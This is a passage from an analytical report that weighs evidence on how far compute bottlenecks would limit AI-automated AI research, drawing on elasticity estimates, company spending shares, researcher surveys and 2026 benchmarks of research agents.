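If the new price counts better algorithms as a price cut, the quantity of compute should be adjusted too. An algorithm that halves the compute a trial needs halves the trial's price and doubles the company's effective compute. If prices and algorithms follow steady trends, adjusting both price and quantity would give a weighted average of 2.58 and 1, or about 1.5, and the estimate of 0.89 would then be weaker evidence of complementarity than it appears.

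### The missing data on research compute

Setting research compute at one-third of training compute has a drastic effect on the frontier regression. K/T is always one-third, so the number of frontier experiments is the same for each company in every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, once as the control and once inside K. Putting K = T/3 into the equation and rearranging leaves

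log H = constant − σ × log(w/r) + σ × log T

The estimate of σ is therefore only the response of headcount to relative wages at a given level of training compute, with the sign reversed. It contains no information about how many experiments companies chose to run. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that a changing ratio could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, which is unsurprising because the same variable is on both sides.

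The model implies that the coefficients on relative wages and training compute in the rearranged equation should both equal σ, apart from their signs. Whitfill and Wu take σ from the wage coefficient alone, which is close to zero. But Cunningham and colleagues cite headcount growth of two- to threefold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024, and growth of four- to fivefold a year in the training compute of leading models. If headcount hardly responds to wages, the regression can fit its growth only with a clearly positive coefficient on training compute, which conflicts with a σ near zero.

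Suppose headcount doubles each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold and chips become 30% cheaper relative to wages. The frontier model then implies a σ of about 0.6 if the number of experiments is constant. That is still strong complementarity, with a ceiling of 2.8 at equal weights, but well short of fixed proportions.

The total-compute regression has a related weakness. Since research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, the estimate of 2.58 measures how training compute per employee moved with relative prices. Companies enlarged their training runs partly because bigger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them, but the regression attributes all of that growth to cheaper chips.

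Whitfill and Wu suggest one reason to prefer the frontier version. If the total-compute version were right, adding training compute as a control should not change the estimate, but the estimate changes enormously. This test would be persuasive if they had measured research compute separately. Here, the control is also the numerator of the ratio that the regression is meant to explain, so adding it would probably change the estimate a lot under either version.

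The one-third figure comes from press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. Nobody outside the company knows how it divides the two categories. Epoch AI notes that the $1 billion was an amortised cost, meaning OpenAI spread the expense over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the research spending $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get the $5 billion of research and development compute given earlier.

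Only about 10% of that $5 billion went on final training runs for released models. Whitfill and Wu apply their ratio to the training compute of released models, so the comparable ratio of research to training is about 9 to 1 rather than 1 to 3, a 28-fold difference. The gap is smaller when measured in operations than in dollars, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during final runs, as Denain and Wu point out. The other 90% also includes spending on synthetic data and unreleased models.

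A 28-fold error would not matter if it were the same every year, because it would change only the constant. Separate constants for each company would also absorb differences between companies' ratios. Denain and Wu's figures imply ratios of about 7 to 1 at Z.ai and 3 to 1 at MiniMax.

The estimates do change if the ratio of research to training compute changes over time. In the invented example, research and training compute grew in step, and σ was 2.6 for total compute and 0.3 for frontier experiments. If research compute had grown twice as much, with all else equal, the estimates would be 3.6 and −0.1. If it had grown half as much, they would be 1.6 and 0.75. This fourfold difference in the growth of research compute is enough to move the frontier estimate from an impossible negative value to one close to the estimate for equipment and skilled labour in the wider economy.

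The ratio has almost certainly changed since. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total spending on compute rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to about $17 billion in 2025, if the $50 billion committed for 2026 is roughly triple the 2025 budget, as Epoch AI estimates. Whitfill and Wu's data end before these changes, and nobody has published the ratio for earlier years.

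### Compute's share of the budget

Ho and Whitfill used company budgets to estimate compute's output elasticity without needing an estimate of σ. If a company minimises its costs, this elasticity equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives a share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill put the share at about 75% after excluding staff who do no research, adding stock-based pay and counting a broader range of research costs. They settled on the average, two-thirds.

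The share also gives an estimate of r, the returns to research. If software progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

r = g_A / (s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L)

Here s is compute's share, and the three logarithmic growth rates are for software efficiency, compute and staff. For OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, Ho and Whitfill used annual growth of about 3-fold in software efficiency, 3.7-fold in compute and 2.3-fold in staff. These figures give an r of about 0.96, at the low end of the values they obtained by counting published papers.

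If hardware is fixed and σ = 1, a compute share of two-thirds cuts the returns to a third of their original value, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 3. Ho now estimates that software progress is tenfold a year, but even that would raise r only to 2.0.

These figures may understate r. OpenAI also draws on outside research, such as academic work, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting those inputs would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation in which algorithms, staff and experimental compute all grow about threefold a year, and got an r of 1. That result doesn't depend on the spending shares, because an average of equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights.

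The reduction in returns on fixed hardware does depend on these estimates, which vary with what counts as research spending. The table gives estimates for OpenAI in 2024 under different definitions. The row that includes pay in company stock uses Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salaries make up 40% of total pay.

| Definition of research spending | Compute | Staff | Compute's share | Returns fall by a factor of |
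|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute and salaries | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 59% | 2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill's central value | – | – | 67% | 3 |
| All R&D compute and total pay | $5 billion | $1.75 billion | 74% | 3.9 |
| All R&D compute and salaries | $5 billion | $0.7 billion | 88% | 8.1 |

The lowest and highest estimates are the least plausible because both leave out stock-based pay. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai give shares of 75% and 72%, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. A share between two-thirds and three-quarters fits most of this evidence.

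Compute's share of spending equals the elasticity only if companies can buy as many chips as they want at the going price. If chips are scarce, an extra one is worth more than it costs, and compute matters more than its share of spending suggests. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company may misjudge what its inputs are worth, and the share then reflects what the company believes they are worth.

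One year's share isn't enough to estimate σ either, because any elasticity fits it with a suitable weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction holds at σ = 1, and with a lower σ the returns would keep falling as the number of automated researchers grew. Shares and prices over several years would be more informative. Denain and Wu took their figures for the Chinese companies from stock-market filings and hoped for similar filings from American developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is one.

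### What researchers expect

Some AI researchers have guessed how much faster they would work with more of one input. Sholto Douglas, then on Google's Gemini team, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Gemini would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". In the Cobb–Douglas case, with a weight of 0.67 on compute, ten times more compute speeds up research by 10^0.67, or about 4.7 times, which is close to his guess.

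The agreement is weaker evidence for σ = 1 than it seems, because it depends on the weight, and one guess about one input can't determine both the weight and the elasticity. With a weight of 0.67 and σ = 0.5, tenfold compute would speed up research only 2.5 times, well below Douglas's guess. But with a weight of 0.88, the highest share in the table above, the same σ gives 4.8 times, and with a weight of 0.59, a σ of 2 gives 5.2 times.

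Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* cites Douglas's remark as evidence that AI companies are short of compute, not researchers. It concludes that a company should not run automated researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people. That would follow only if extra labour of ordinary quality were nearly worthless, which a high return to compute doesn't show. The magazine also guesses that experiments take only about 10% of AI companies' compute. But at OpenAI in 2024, research and development other than final training runs took about two-thirds of the company's compute.

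Douglas did give a reason to doubt the value of extra staff. He said that compute and research taste held Gemini back more than engineering work did, and he wondered why Google could not put many more of its nearly 200,000 employees on the project. He saw this mainly as an organisational problem, which automated researchers might not share.

Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who took part in the same conversation, said that his own team, which studied what happens inside AI models (interpretability), urgently needed engineers. Teams therefore differ in which input they are short of.

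In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies the opposite question, about how more labour would affect the pace of AI progress. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times faster than a human, so there is 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips. Forethought summarised the answers as progress 2 to 20 times faster. The individual estimates, converted here into speed-ups, varied with the amount of progress in question.

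| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for 3 years' worth of progress, 2–2.5 for 10 years' worth, 3 for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, 2.5–3.3 for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5–10 for 10 years' worth |

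The researchers disagreed about whether the bottleneck would ease or tighten. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speed-ups over longer stretches of progress, as Davidson's argument about reorganisation predicts. Researcher 4 expected the initial speed-up to fade.

They differed even more on how far thinking could raise the output from each unit of compute. Estimates of the gain from eliminating all bugs in experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold. For better allocation of people and chips, the lowest estimate was 5% and the highest was 10- to 100-fold. Forethought found the five people through its professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect rapid progress.

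With equal weights, a speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour implies a σ of 0.50, and a speed-up of 20 implies 0.93. All the answers then point to complements, because they are below the speed-up of 30 that a Cobb–Douglas function would give. But equal weights contradict both the spending data and Douglas's guess.

The interviews and that guess are together enough to calculate both the weight and the elasticity. If tenfold compute makes research 5 times faster, then σ is 0.75 if the extra labour makes it 2 times faster, 0.84 if 3 times, 1.04 if 10 times and 1.15 if 20 times. The corresponding weight on compute falls from 0.77 to 0.67, which is surprisingly close to the most plausible spending shares. The ceiling on research is about 2.2 times today's pace at the lowest σ, and there is no ceiling when σ is above 1.

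This calculation uses offhand guesses by six people, who had different companies in mind. It also treats 30 copies at 30 times human speed as equivalent to 900 ordinary workers. The result is sensitive to small changes in the answers, too. A tenfold speed-up from extra labour would imply a σ of 0.95 if Douglas had said four times faster instead of five, and 1.14 if he had said six.

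## The tasks that make up AI research

Extra thinking saves compute mainly by improving the choice and design of experiments, so the savings depend on which research tasks AI agents do well. Faster coding lets a project start its next experiment sooner, but the experiment still needs the same amount of compute.

### Lists of research tasks

O\*NET, the official US list of occupations, breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. The closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises these tasks as too broad for tracking automation. The first task, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

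Studies of AI research itself are more specific. Epoch AI interviewed researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), when developers of AI tests were choosing tasks piecemeal, by what seemed relevant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows that study in dividing the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Epoch AI's newer list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI drew the tasks from published work and brainstorming, and split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also rated how far AI had automated each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (works alone), but the ratings are its own judgements.

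The lists disagree about what designing an experiment includes. Chan and colleagues count writing code and preparing data as part of it, while Epoch AI puts them under building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next. A claim that AI can design experiments may therefore mean only that it can write the code for them.

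A shortage of compute would be most visible in the time researchers spend waiting for runs to finish. Neither Epoch AI's six categories nor Chan and colleagues' four stages include waiting, because it isn't a task.

### One project from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if a filter removed repetitive documents from its training text. The same chips could be used to test dozens of other ideas, so someone has to judge whether this one is worth testing. The researcher then designs the experiment, choosing the size of the trial model, the existing filter to compare with, the measure of success and the number of repeats. These decisions use almost no compute, but they determine how much the rest of the project will use.

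Next, the researcher or an agent writes the new filter, applies it to the text and adapts the training program. The job then waits for free chips and runs for two days, while someone checks that it hasn't crashed. A silent bug can do more damage than a crash. If the filter also deletes every table, for example, the run finishes normally but its result is misleading, and the team has to pay for a second run.

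If the filtered text lowers the model's error by 1%, the researcher has to decide whether that is a real gain or luck. If the result is convincing, the researcher asks for a larger trial, which might need a hundred times as much compute and would take chips from other projects. The team also has to coordinate with colleagues who are changing other parts of the same training process, because two improvements that work separately may not work together.

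### Time spent and time required

No AI company appears to have published measurements of how its researchers divide their time between these tasks. Chan and colleagues propose software that would classify what researchers do on their screens into categories such as coding, designing experiments, meetings and checking AI output, but they report no data. They also note that the software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, which may be among the most important for this question.

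OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers the nearest substitute. It sorts the text that the company's coding agents produce into Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026 most of this text was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. These figures cover only the work that researchers give to agents, so planning could still fill much of a researcher's own day because agents do so little of it. Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work but doesn't give a measurement.

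Even good time records would not show how much time each task requires. If AI makes coding ten times faster and researchers respond by writing ten times as much code, coding still takes up the same share of their day, although each piece of code takes a tenth of the time.

Records of working time also leave out waiting. Suppose the filtering project takes 10 hours of coding, 5 hours of design and interpretation, and a 48-hour run that needs 1 hour of checking. The run accounts for 6% of the researcher's working time but 76% of the project's total time. Instant coding would save 63% of the working time but only 16% of the total time. The wait matters less if the researcher has other useful work to do in the meantime. A model that combines tasks into total output therefore needs more information than a breakdown of the working day provides.

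### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision (Fortune, 2026).

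By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. OpenAI's more informative finding is that, over the previous six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

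The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown greatly, so the record doesn't show that agents helped OpenAI use scarce compute more efficiently. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important constraint as other constraints ease.

An incident that month gives some idea of how scarce chips already were. After tests suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to one type of experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The quick shift suggests that they had plenty of other experiments waiting, though OpenAI's data don't show how valuable those were.

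### Problems with a clear score

AI agents do best when someone else has set the goal and decided how to measure success. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner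 also gave agents measurable targets, such as reducing deception and sycophancy in AI models. The best of the agents' training methods reduced these failures significantly.

Agents gained far less on a problem that people had already worked on intensively. METR tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. It estimated that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, so even the best agent fell behind people after an improvement of roughly 1.2%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

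Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up wasted compute because the agents had constant access to four servers of H100 chips, so this range is weak evidence of how much compute good automated research would need.

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that current agents usually either can do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. If so, the returns to spending more on agents diminish quickly, even with plenty of chips.

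### Whole projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had those papers' authors review the agents' work. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and additional credits for chips. The agents did almost all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

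The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong after early tests gave poor results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper reporting that none had worked. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

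A lack of compute did not hold these agents back. Neither used all its chip time, and each spent less than half its budget for AI models. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. The papers scored so low that these biases probably did not change the verdict, but they could affect the explanation of why the agents did poorly. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or reasoned badly.

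A bigger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on such open-ended work. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents could speed up much of AI research even if they can't write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much AI development relies on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score.

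### Research taste

Researchers use the word "taste" for judgement about which problems matter, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements and rated them again. The test used 92 pairs in which one proposal had a clearly higher rating. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the test measures only agreement with experts.

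*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose topics and methods similar to the researchers' but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the proposals furthest below the papers on their chances of success. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which the agents started well but struggled to turn their ideas into convincing experiments.

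Agents may be better at choosing the next step within a project. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its own researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had Claude models suggest what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general. Such judgement can be valuable, though. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), advice from a model trained to choose between directions raised another agent's success rate on long tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%.

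*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most relevant test for σ because it measures taste by how much compute it saves. In each of eight research problems, the model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

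Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it matched the experts with less than half the chip time. But the problems were small and came with a quick, precise score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not faced the harder version, but it suggests that much of the agents' skill depends on clear feedback.

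The multiplier has risen about 85-fold since GPT-4, and has doubled every three months since December 2025. Most of the rise came from models catching up with people, and only the part above 1 lets a company get more out of its chips than its human researchers already do. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have risen much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The two trends are compatible because extra experiments add little to the score late in a project, so a slightly better result can be equivalent to a large saving of compute.

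Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either. The results therefore show better use of known methods, which may stop yielding gains sooner than research that produces new methods.

The table gives the main input for each task and a representative result for agents in 2026.

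| Task | Main input | Agents in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Human judgement | Behind experts: 60% agreement on proposals, against an estimated 77% | Baig and colleagues |
| Designing an experiment | Human judgement, inference compute | Ahead of experts on small problems with a clear score | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Writing code | Inference compute | Wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, as of May | Anthropic |
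| Preparing data | Inference compute | Could build datasets, but relied on hand-picked or artificial ones | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Running and watching jobs | Experimental compute, waiting time | Ran hundreds of experiments unaided | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Debugging | Inference compute | Overcame every technical obstacle but one | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Interpreting results | Human judgement | Behind experts at telling real gains from luck | Jaffe and Sherburn |
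| Deciding what to scale up | Human judgement, experimental compute | No direct test; people still decide at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Coordinating | Human working time | No direct test; agents' papers were hard to follow | Kirgis and colleagues |

### Which tasks can save compute

Choosing trials better can save the most compute when most trials are a waste. If only one trial in ten is worth running, a researcher who could always identify it would get ten times as much out of the same chips. The true limit is less clear, because failed trials also teach researchers something, but the share of useful trials gives a rough idea of how much compute better choices can save.

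Selecting experiments perfectly would require predicting their results without running them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same project. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the best possible, which is less than perfect because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time.

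Researchers can save compute by stopping bad runs early. If half of all runs are hopeless and researchers can recognise them after a fifth of the planned time, stopping them saves 40% of the compute. Agents made little use of early stopping in TasteVal. Claude Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and rarely cancelled one except for a bug, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

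Smaller trials help only if their results hold at full scale. The agents in the shadow evaluations saved compute by testing ambitious ideas on small datasets, and may have discarded good ones as a result. The agents' method for supervising strong models worked in small tests but not cleanly at full scale.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured a trade of thinking for compute by making Opus 5.0 reason for much longer between experiments. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised the total cost of a run by 53%. At that efficiency, the same score takes 28% less chip time. By their cost figures, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run and saved about $28 worth of chip time. If the percentage saving and the cost of thinking stayed the same, the extra thinking would pay for itself in projects of more than about 200 chip-hours, which is small by the standards of leading AI companies.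 However, the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no saving.

Faster coding and debugging mainly save people's time. They save compute only when they prevent faulty runs or make the training program more efficient.

Thinking is also a poor substitute for repeating an experiment when results are noisy. Suppose identical runs differ with a standard deviation of s, and a new method improves the score by δ. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n), so the improvement is two standard errors above zero when n is about 8(s/δ)². Each method needs 8 runs if the improvement is as large as s, and 32 if it is half as large. The best human experts in TasteVal measured this noise in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than the noise, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A researcher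 with better judgement may therefore use more compute at the start of a project, and can reduce the number of repeats only by finding a less noisy test or a larger improvement.

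## Whether faster work on some tasks speeds up the whole

AI agents write most of the code at some leading AI companies, but people still choose the research questions and judge the results. Whitfill and Wu model such agents as extra labour that can do everything a researcher does. Economists who study automation usually treat them as capital that takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people. On the second view, how much agents speed up a whole project depends on how much the remaining tasks limit output.

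### Amdahl's law and the O-ring

The simplest answer comes from computing. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If tasks that take a share p of the original time become s times as fast, and the tasks follow one another, the job becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% as long, a speed-up of 2.2. Even instant coding would give a speed-up of only 2.5.

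The law applies when each project needs the same amount of every task as before. But when coding becomes faster, a team may change how it works, for example by writing software to do checks that people used to do by hand. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists also use σ for this elasticity, although it describes tasks rather than labour and capital.

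In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, mistakes rather than delays limit output. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product works only when all ten steps go right, and a worker gets each step right 95% of the time, the product works 60% of the time. If a machine does five of the steps perfectly, the figure rises to 77%, and it can't rise further until someone improves the other five. If a machine took over one step and got it right only half the time, output would roughly halve, however fast the machine worked.

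Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this idea to automation. When a machine takes over some steps, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. If the extra time halves the worker's errors on the remaining five steps, the product works 88% of the time. Looking at each step separately would miss this gain.

Multiplying success rates is equivalent to setting σ to 1. The ceiling exists because no step's success rate can exceed 100%, so mistakes can limit the gains from automation even where tasks are not strong complements.

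### Benjamin Jones's three quantities

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget among many tasks. Machines do some of the tasks, and "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of better AI depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and σ, which determines the strength of the bottlenecks. If machines account for a share s of spending and become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

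[s × λ^(−(1 − σ)) + 1 − s]^(−1/(1 − σ))

As σ approaches 0, this becomes Amdahl's law, with the share of spending in place of the share of time.

About a third of research spending in the United States goes on things other than labour. With σ = 0.5, machines of unlimited productivity at the tasks they already do would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of those tasks and the other equipment doesn't improve, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Much larger gains require machines to take over work that people do now. If machines of unlimited productivity took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Progress can't become ten times as fast until machines do about half of today's human tasks, however productive they are.

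The team in this model can spend what it saves on one task on all the others, but an AI research team may not be able to. Suppose AI takes over all the human work at an AI company for almost nothing, and experimental compute made up two-thirds of the original budget. With σ = 0.5, research runs 2.25 times as fast if the company spends the savings on more chips, but only 1.5 times as fast if it can't get more chips.

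The value of 0.5 comes from Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's study of research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their estimates implied complementarity in every field, with a median σ of about 0.5. But the study compared teams with different members, not different machines, so it measures how well one colleague makes up for another. That may be a poor guide to how well more coding makes up for less interpretation.

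Benjamin Jones also points out that computers do in a minute calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if calculation made up 5% of the original budget, a millionfold improvement would only double the pace of economics even at σ = 1.

### Tadepalli's model of AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a task model to AI research itself. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research output rises, compared with people working alone, by at most a factor of

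(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When AI does 90% of the tasks, people move to the remaining 10% and put ten times as much work into each. This alone raises output tenfold, and if σ is near 0, there is almost no further gain. If tasks can partly replace one another, abundant AI work also makes up for some of the scarce human work. At σ = 0.61, this can multiply output by about another 37, so the ceiling is about 370 times the original output.

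| Share of tasks that AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 35 | 3,480 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |

A company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get near the higher ceilings. At α = 0.9 and σ = 0.61, AI labour equal to 100 times the human workforce raises output 68-fold, and 1,000 times the workforce raises it about 210-fold.

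Tadepalli takes the 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. GATE allows a range from 0.17 to 0.83, which at α = 0.9 gives ceilings from 16 to 760,000. The 0.61 draws on estimates of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy, so it is borrowed from another context, like the 0.7 that Epoch AI took from manufacturing. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks.

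In the model, a software intelligence explosion also has two conditions. The compute needed to run AI has to fall fast enough, so that the same chips supply more and more AI labour. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, so that the ceiling keeps rising. For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of times efficiency or the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the ceiling (0.60 to 8.22).

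In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the distributions only span the published evidence. The largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, accounting for 45% of it, is how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. The estimates used range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

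Learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, because automation is so fast in this model that people's tasks seldom hold research back for long. With the other inputs at their central values, the return for the ceiling would be about 1.35 even if σ were 0. The assumed speed of automation depends heavily on how work is spread across long tasks, which Tadepalli estimates from METR's timings of people doing 15 tasks of more than four hours. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so the 2% applies only to substitution between human and AI work. A shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent an explosion in many of the 49%.

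### What trials of AI tools measure

Many researchers have measured how AI changes people's speed at particular tasks. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Alex Imas, 2026) summarises trials in writing, programming and other work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) describes a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on product ideas, which suited AI, and the rest on a business problem chosen because AI did badly at it. About two-thirds of each group, picked at random, could use GPT-4.

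| Work | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing press releases and similar documents | 444 professionals | Faster by 0.8 standard deviations, quality higher by 0.4 |
| Consulting tasks that suited AI | 385 consultants | 12.2% more tasks completed, 25.1% faster |
| Consulting problem that did not suit AI | 373 consultants | Correct answers fell from 84% to about 65% |
| Programming at three large companies | Nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more proposed changes completed |
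| Programming in familiar open-source projects | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% slower |

On the problem that did not suit AI, the consultants with GPT-4 still finished 18–30% sooner on average, but they made more mistakes. In an O-ring process, those mistakes could reduce the value of the final product by far more than the time saved would add, so a trial that measured only speed could mistakenly be read as a success.

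Most of these trials tested autocomplete tools or chatbots, so their results are a poor guide to the size of today's gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the earlier trials it reviews as tests of such tools, though other economists classify the tools in the last trial, which METR ran in early 2025, as agents.

These trials would not show σ even if they were up to date. Each trial varies only access to AI and measures output on the work people used it for. This gives an estimate of how productive AI is at a task, but not of the task's share of the whole job or how well the task can replace others.

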